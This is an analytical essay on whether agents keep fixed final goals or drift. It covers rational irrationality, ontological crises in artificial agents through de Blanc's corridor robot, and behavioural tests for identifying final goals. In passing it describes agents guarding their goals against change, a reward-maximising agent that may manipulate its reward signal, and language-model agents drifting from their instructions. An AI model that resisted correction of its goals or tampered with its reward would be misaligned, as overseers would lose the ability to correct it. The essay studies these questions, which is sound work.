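Suppose there is no court, delegate or second encounter, and the proposer can see exactly what the responder wants for its own sake. A materialist responder, who wants only units, knows she will get 1 unit as she is but would get 4 if she resented unfairness. Because she wants more units, she has a reason to become someone who also resents unfairness.

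In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls cases like this rational irrationality. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family afterward anyway, since they could identify him. So he takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He says he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is crazy.

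The drug wears off, so the next day the man again acts out of love for his children. A permanent change of goal is harder to justify, and whether it serves the old goal depends on how much the agent will still do for that goal afterwards. If the gardeners can add resentment and keep their love of gardens, they will have 4 units to spend on gardens instead of 1. Even if one proposer in twenty misjudges them and offers 1, which they refuse, they will average 3.8 units.

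But suppose the proposer is generous only to agents that don't care mainly about gardens. If the changed gardeners spent a share *s* of their units on gardens, 4*s* units would go to gardens. By their original goal, changing would be worthwhile only if *s* were more than a quarter. Below that, changing would give them more influence but fewer gardens. Refusing would then leave them a quarter as rich as a rival who changed, but it wouldn't be a mistake by their own standards.

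A defender of fixed goals can answer that the responder needs only a new policy. She could still want nothing but units and refuse every offer below 4, because people who follow that policy get better offers. The evolutionary models rule this out by assuming that each individual does whatever best serves its preferences at the moment of choice. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it can be rational to act on it even when the act itself makes one worse off. Parfit disagreed because he thought it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, as in the case of the drugged man.

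If Gauthier is right, a fixed-goal agent can be as convincing as a resentful one, provided that others can see its policy. The two would be hard to tell apart, because both would turn down 1 unit from a stranger they will never meet again. But once they had no more encounters ahead of them, the fixed-goal agent would not object if somebody offered to remove its readiness to refuse. The resentful agent might still object, because it thinks people shouldn't put up with unfairness.

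If the agent can't hold to such a policy, or can't convince others of it, the hard case counts against instrumental flexibility, because a final goal has to change. The responder must come to hate unfairness for its own sake, as Kate came to love surgery, or a proposer who can see her goals will offer her only 1 unit. Her resentment is then more than a means, even if she adopted it to get more units.

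The hard case gives much less support to value drift, because changing the materialist's goal would serve the old one. An agent that allowed itself such changes could make the right one as soon as it understood the situation, while a drifting lineage would have to wait for that change to arise through drift. The same is true of Omohundro's system with its visible desire for revenge.

The new goal also has to last until the responder answers the offer. If her resentment might fade before then, offering 1 earns the proposer, on average, 9 times the chance that it has faded, while offering 4 earns him 6. He will offer 1 if that chance is above two thirds. So occasional drift does little harm, but a responder who could drop her resentment whenever it became inconvenient would get no benefit from it. Someone who really hates unfairness has a reason to keep hating it, the same reason Bostrom gives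 for guarding one's final goals. The responder is convincing because her new goal is itself hard to change.

Nobody has measured how often agents outside models face the hard case, in which others can see their final goals but can't be satisfied by a contract, a delegate, a reputation or a policy. In that case, a lineage that always resented unfairness would get 4 from the first encounter and never need to change. It is harder to start with the right goal if people sometimes compete for fish and sometimes hunt together, since spite helps when they compete and altruism helps when they hunt. An agent could start with a final goal that made it spiteful when fishing and generous when hunting, but only if somebody had foreseen both situations.

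## How general a final goal can be and still count as fixed

An agent that is spiteful when fishing and generous when hunting might have one final goal that covers both situations, or two goals that each apply in one. Its behaviour is the same either way. If people can choose whichever description they like, the dispute about fixed goals becomes empty, because anyone can describe a change in a lineage's values as a means to some wider goal.

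Such a description is always available. Let *h*\* be everything a lineage does over its whole history, and define a utility function over possible histories *h*:

*u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and 0 otherwise.

The lineage maximises this function perfectly, and the function never changes. A lineage that first wants gardens, then wealth and finally war has therefore had a fixed goal all along, which was to do exactly what it did. But nobody could have used the function to predict anything, because nobody could have written it down until the lineage had finished.

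Someone could use the same trick to describe any stubborn habit as a final goal. Suppose a man still drives to work over an old bridge, although a more convenient one opened a year ago. They could say that he wants to cross the old bridge for its own sake, and that his values will have drifted if he ever switches.

Hanson and Callard discuss a version of this problem in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*. Hanson suggests that people could begin to doubt their values by looking for inconsistencies, such as wanting the blue pen today and the red pen tomorrow. But a person can always answer that her values depend on context, so wanting different pens on different days is fine. If she gives that answer every time, no inconsistency can count against her values. Callard adds that someone who objects to inconsistency seems to be criticising her values on the basis of another value, consistency.

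Calling a lineage's goal fixed is informative only if we can state the goal before the world changes and the goal rules out at least one way of living that would have succeeded. An instrumentalist might say that Millgram's career changers have the goal of obtaining whatever their pleasures are evidence of. This goal is extremely general but not empty, because we can state it in advance and it rules out taking a pill that makes every job feel wonderful, even if employees who take the pill get promoted faster.

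### From one song to whatever survives

Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson describes to Grace a series of increasingly abstract values. Someone who likes a particular song might accept losing it as long as people still liked hip hop, and accept losing hip hop as long as they still liked music. She might even accept the end of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex, difficult and impressive and left room for skill and expression. It bothers Hanson that there is no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that the principle is to preserve whatever you do value.

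Grace's answer seems right, but it helps only people who know how general their own goals are. Hanson argues in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* that people's values are usually detailed enough for the world they will typically face, but very vague about all the other worlds they might have faced. Given a choice picked at random from all possible choices, most people would hardly know what to do, and would react to superficial features of the situation. For example, a fan who has always been able to hear hip hop has never had to find out whether she cares about hip hop in particular or music in general.

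People can rule things out before they can say what they want. Grace isn't sure what she fundamentally cares about, but she is fairly sure she wouldn't like a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger.

Narrow goals are easily lost, but broadening them may preserve little of what the agent values. Suppose a hip hop fan can leave her successors only one instruction. She values a future with hip hop at 100, one with only other kinds of music at 40, and one without music at 0.

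- If she tells them to preserve hip hop, they have a 30 per cent chance of managing it, and otherwise all music dies out. The instruction is worth 30.
- If she tells them to preserve music, they have a 90 per cent chance, but only a tenth of the futures with music include hip hop. The instruction is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40), or about 41.
- If she tells them to survive by any means, they certainly will, but only one in twenty of the resulting futures has any music. If a tenth of those include hip hop, the instruction is worth about 2.

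With these invented figures, she does best with an instruction of intermediate generality. If hip hop were easier to preserve, she would do better with the narrowest one.

But she could also leave her successors the whole scale, telling them to aim for hip hop and settle for other music if they must. A final goal can rank every level of the scale, so she doesn't have to pick just one. This weakens Hanson's worry but doesn't remove it, because the fan still has to assign numbers to futures she has never imagined. If her descendants lose their hearing and come to enjoy patterns in magnetic fields, she may have no idea whether that is worth 40 or 0.

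The most general goal is to want whatever the survivors turn out to want. A lineage with this goal would never have to resist a change in its values, because it would value every future with survivors equally. It could never be at a disadvantage among survivors, but it also wouldn't preserve anything in particular.

Even Hanson doesn't go that far. When Mowshowitz asks him what future would make him wish nobody had built the AI systems, he finds it hard to judge, but says vast uniformity would disappoint him. He hopes for something interesting, with many complex parts interacting. That rules out a universe of identical paperclips, however successful the paperclip makers are.

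Hanson also tells Mowshowitz that a creature loyal mainly to its lineage will win out over one loyal to its current configuration, because a creature willing to adapt is by definition more adaptive. Loyalty to a lineage can itself be a fixed final goal, so if Hanson is right, a creature with a general fixed goal will win out over one with a narrow fixed goal, and it can do so without value drift.

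How general a goal loyalty to one's descendants is depends on who counts as a descendant. Hanson would count artificial minds that inherited some of our design features, or some of our key choices, such as democracy over autocracy. A lineage that insisted on democracy would still be ruling out autocracy, even though it might lose to a lineage that didn't insist. If it counted any mind that came after it as a descendant, including machines its enemies had built to replace it, its loyalty would rule out almost nothing.

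### Goals about things that turn out not to exist

A goal can lose its object even if nothing in the world has changed, because the agent may discover that the world was never as it supposed. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the online discussion forum LessWrong, describes the crisis an agent goes through when that model changes, and gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Her goals came from a particular view of the world, and without that view they may be obsolete or even make no sense.

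An agent with a fixed final goal may keep acting the same way even after learning that the goal is almost certainly unachievable. Suppose a woman's only final goal is to serve a god, and her confidence that the god exists falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Praying is worth 10 to her if the god exists and nothing if not, so it is now worth 0.1 on average. Farming is worth nothing either way, except that she has to eat in order to pray. Praying is still her best option, so she prays as much as before. If she becomes certain that there is no god, all her options are worth the same and she can no longer use her goal to choose between them.

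de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks how an artificial agent could avoid this. His example is a machine schooled in classical physics, whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces its classical model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them.

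A designer can avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely by what the agent senses, since it has the same senses whatever it believes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, always tries to maximise its reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may try to manipulate it.

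The machine could also make predictions with any model but evaluate the results in its original terms. For example, it could use quantum theory to predict an outcome, then describe that outcome in terms of atoms before deciding how good it was. But it would still need a rule for translating one description into the other, which was the original problem.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc proposes such a rule and tries it on a robot in a corridor. The robot's model of the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move one square left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares, but its goal gives values to only four.

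The method is to find a map φ that matches each new square *x* with old squares *s*, using probabilities where no single old square fits. The robot then values each new square at the average value of the old squares it matches:

*U*′(*x*) = Σ φ(*s* | *x*) × *U*(*s*).

The map should make the two models as nearly interchangeable as possible. To check this, de Blanc also needs a second map from the old squares back to the new ones. The program translates a new square into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the robot will see. De Blanc measures every mismatch with the quantity that Blume and Easley use to penalise traders for inaccurate beliefs, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest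 total mismatch.

The best maps his program found match the left and right ends with the old left and right ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle square matches the old second and third squares with probability about one half each.

The fit isn't perfect, because five squares can't be mapped onto four without losing something. The new model predicts that if the robot moves right from the middle, it will certainly be on the fourth square. Translating into the old model and back gives that square a probability of only about 36 per cent, and wrongly puts the robot at the right end about half the time. But this doesn't affect the robot's goal. The old right end had a value of 1 and the other squares had 0, so the new right end gets 1 and the robot walks to it, as most people would expect.

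The inexact part of the map matters for a robot with a more detailed goal. Suppose it valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. De Blanc's map gives the five squares values of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Somebody else might find even spacing more natural, with values of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Both translations put the squares in the same order, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot can choose between the second square for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the right end and a 70 per cent chance of the left end. The gamble is worth 0.9 under either translation. The robot takes the second square under de Blanc's values, where that square is worth 1, but gambles under even spacing, where it is worth 0.75.

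De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, that it covers only models with a finite number of states, and that it would take too much computation for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and possible movements never change, so it would not be enough for a lineage that acquired new bodies.

### Interpretation or drift

De Blanc also mentions a less plausible answer, that the original robot should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old model, the fourth square was both the right end and three steps from the left end, so the robot's goal didn't have to specify which of these mattered. In the new model, the right end is the fifth square but the fourth is still three steps from the left end, and the old goal fits either square.

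Whether choosing one of these translations is value drift depends on what the goal required. The robot needed some translation to act on the goal, but the goal didn't determine which one. If the robot chooses by a rule it already had, it makes sense to say that it has interpreted its goal. If it picks the fourth square because the power socket is there, it has based its choice on something other than its goal.

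Suppose many robots choose between the two squares at random, and those near the socket run longer and get copied more often. After a while, nearly all robots will want to stand on the fourth square. Selection has changed the lineage's values, although every robot's new goal was a reasonable reading of its old one.

Exact copying wouldn't prevent this. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs of his program, which started from random values and found several different solutions that no small adjustment could improve. Two perfect copies of an agent, with the same evidence, could therefore settle on different translations. If a lineage went through ten such crises and each left two acceptable translations, its branches could end up with 1,024 different goals even though every step looked faithful.

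A lineage could avoid this by deciding in advance how to break ties. It might prefer the simplest translation, or the one that gives similar values to states a short step apart. It could also let one branch choose and have the rest adopt its choice, provided they were close enough to hear about it in time. The lineage would then have to copy these rules along with its original utility function. If it copied only the utility function, its goal would be fixed in the worlds its founders understood but only partly specified in others.

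An agent can often use a new theory to work out much of how to translate its old goal into the new terms. Special relativity changed which speeds are possible, but physicists can also use it to calculate how speeds combine and how acceleration changes them, so an agent with a goal about speed would know more or less what to do. The believer is in a worse position, since she can't learn what to serve instead from the evidence against her god.

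Gillis goes much further in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, concluding that if loosely held values are the only way through these crises, any mind that can do pioneering science must be open to value drift. Such a mind's values could keep changing and might settle on one that minds with many different starting values tend to reach, such as keeping as many options open as possible. Gillis therefore considers people's imperfect utility functions useful, because they let people survive a change in their picture of the world.

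Gillis's argument depends on there being no other option. De Blanc's robot is a small counterexample, because it replaces its model and then uses a definite procedure to arrive at a definite goal. But the example is very small, and nobody has shown that a similar procedure would work for a mind that had to invent quantum mechanics. The argument also doesn't rule out a stopgap, in which a fixed-goal agent keeps gathering flexible influence while it works out what its goal means, as long as it still has some reason to think the answer will be worth having.

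### Whether there is a separate goal to keep

De Blanc's method requires the agent to store its utility function separately from its habits. Some chess programs have this structure. One part scores positions and another searches for moves that lead to good scores, so if a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look for losing moves. Everitt and colleagues also give their agents a separate utility function.

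It isn't clear why a mind that acquired its abilities by learning would end up with a separate final goal. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments explain why an agent with such a goal would protect it, but not how the agent came to have it. Training strengthens whatever works in the situations that come up, so it could produce many values, each tied to certain situations, with no single purpose behind them.

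People may be like this. Someone brought up not to steal or kill, and to be kind, has values that work well in daily life but hardly help her choose between two charities. She might adopt a new principle, that she should do as much good as possible with her money, and then notice that following it would mean stealing from a rich neighbour. So she limits the principle to money that is already hers. Her old values gave her a reason to find a new one and restricted what it could be, but didn't determine it.

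*Value systematization* describes a related process, in which an agent replaces many particular values with a few simpler ones that cover more cases. It compares this to grokking, in which a neural network keeps training after its error on the training examples has stopped falling and becomes much better at new examples. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which tend to generalize well. In Hanson's terms, such an agent climbs the ladder to more general values and may forget the more particular ones below.

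An agent that keeps its final goal separate from its general values could use those values without being changed by them. Suppose it loves two particular people and wants nothing else. It might work for everyone's welfare because that would help those two and be simpler than following them around. If they moved away, it would lose interest in the people left behind. A human who had done the same work for twenty years probably wouldn't. Perhaps people have a flaw that lets means turn into ends. Or perhaps their original love was never precise enough to exclude strangers, and caring about strangers is a way of making it precise. The first explanation fits better when people can still see clearly what they used to want, and the second when they find, on reflection, that their old value was confused.

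An agent's early values could be stable because many later values depend on them, with no separate level of final goals above the rest. Plant genes offer an analogy. The genes plants use to make chlorophyll hardly change, while their other genes evolve in ways that help the plants reproduce. A biologist could therefore make some good predictions by treating the chlorophyll genes as final and all the others as existing to pass them on. But the same process of selection acts on all of these genes. The chlorophyll genes hardly change because they came early, and so many later genes depend on them that almost any replacement would break something.

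The comparison is a useful warning against treating everything stable as final, but it has limits. Evolutionary biologists often describe each gene as promoting copies of itself, so it is odd to ask which genes the species is for. The comparison also suggests that means regularly become ends once other things depend on them, but many people do a job for thirty years and arrange their lives around it without ever coming to love it, while others love something the first time they try it.

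A company may be a closer comparison. Its founders hire people to serve their aims, and those people hire others. Most employees who stop being useful lose their jobs, but some become hard to dismiss, and a large workforce can pressure its leaders. The founders might still set up a system to keep everyone working for the original aims if they could lose nothing by it. Similarly, even if an agent's values are tangled together today, a more capable agent might still separate them.

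AI agents built on language models are a mixed case. Their users usually give them a task in written instructions, which are separate from the habits they acquired in training. If such an agent neglects its task after many hours of work, the written goal hasn't changed, but it has less influence on what the agent does. If repeating the instructions brings the agent back to the task, that suggests it had lost track of them, whereas if it still pursues something else, that is better evidence of a competing aim. Measuring how long an agent sticks to its instructions doesn't by itself distinguish between these explanations.

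### Three marks of a final goal

A goal's origin doesn't show whether it is final, because a means can become an end. LessWrong calls this "subgoal stomp" and gives human values such as health and status as an example. Behaviour is a better guide. Three things seem to help identify an agent's final goals: what it spends its resources on once competition ends, what it refuses to change, and what it drops once that thing is no longer useful.

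The gardeners differ from the rival that has come to love saving because they will spend their savings on planting once there is nothing left to compete for.

An observer may have to wait billions of years for this. Slack may also let an agent's goals drift, so the observer might see a goal that appeared only after the competition. And spending that looks like enjoyment can be investment. Hanson tells Mowshowitz, in Lantz's paraphrase, that much play is necessary for work because workers have to experiment and explore, though people often think of play as waste.

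An observer could get earlier evidence by offering the agent something it can't save or use to compete. If the gardeners receive a voucher for one garden that expires tonight, they will use it, because they gain nothing by waiting. The rival will have no use for it. The observer must already have some idea of what the agent might want in order to choose what to offer.

Resistance to change is a less reliable sign that a goal is final. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that agents' reasons for guarding their values make it hard to build a machine that learns values as it works. The machine can't start with no motives, because then it would have no reason to learn, and whatever motives it has may influence what it learns next. So resistance is good evidence that an agent has some goal to protect, but what it defends may be only a means to that goal.

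Suppose twenty of an agent's habits depend on a value it acquired early. Replacing the value would raise its yearly income by 2 per cent, but relearning the habits would cost it 1 per cent of a year's income each, or 20 per cent in total. It would need ten years to recover the loss, so it will refuse if it expects to retire in five. Its refusal could be mistaken for loyalty to a final goal, but the agent would agree at once if someone offered to replace the habits as well.

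Agents also sometimes give up final goals willingly, as the materialist responder would to get better offers. A fairer test of resistance is to offer to replace the goal, with a guarantee that everything else the agent wants will go just as well. Grace would let her taste for broccoli be replaced on these terms, but not her wish to enjoy her food. The test requires the agent to believe the guarantee, because a suspicious agent will refuse every replacement.

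The test that comes closest to the definition of a final goal is whether an agent stops pursuing something once it is no longer useful. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't. Someone who eats chocolate because she likes it doesn't need any belief about her health, and may keep eating it even when she has good reason to stop. But bounded agents are slow to notice when something has become useless. A man who still drives over an old bridge after a new one opens may not know about the new one, or may never have thought about using it. An observer should tell him about it, give him a map and wait a few weeks before concluding that he values the old bridge for its own sake.

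The three tests give different results in some of the cases discussed so far.

| What the agent does | When competition ends | When offered a free replacement | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gardener saves | Plants gardens instead | Accepts | Stops saving |
| A rival loves saving | Keeps saving | Refuses | Keeps saving |
| A man uses the old bridge | May keep using it | Accepts | Keeps using it until he thinks about it |
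| A forgetful bird searches neglected corridors | Keeps searching | Can't consider the offer | Keeps searching |
| A responder resents unfair offers | Still refuses them | Refuses | Still refuses them |

The gardener, the rival and the responder are clear cases. The man seems to have a final goal only until someone explains the alternative, so his case becomes clear with time and information. The bird passes the tests of spending and usefulness, because its inner reward for searching doesn't depend on finding worms, but it can't resist a change it can't understand. So an agent can have a final goal without resisting changes to it, and resistance is a sign of a final goal only in agents that can think about their own motives.

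When the tests still disagree after the agent has had time and information, usefulness should probably count most. But an agent with many local values may give no stable answer. It might keep a promise to an old friend after the promise has become pointless, break the same promise to a stranger, and have no view about which choice showed what it really wanted. Such an agent wants some things for their own sake, but it has no complete list of them that its successors could copy into a different world.

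The tests also help with very general goals. A lineage that claims to want only something complex and enjoyable should be able to name an offer it would refuse, such as an empire ten times as large in which nobody enjoys anything. If it would accept any change that made it larger, even with no rivals to fear and no later use for the extra size, then it wants size for its own sake.
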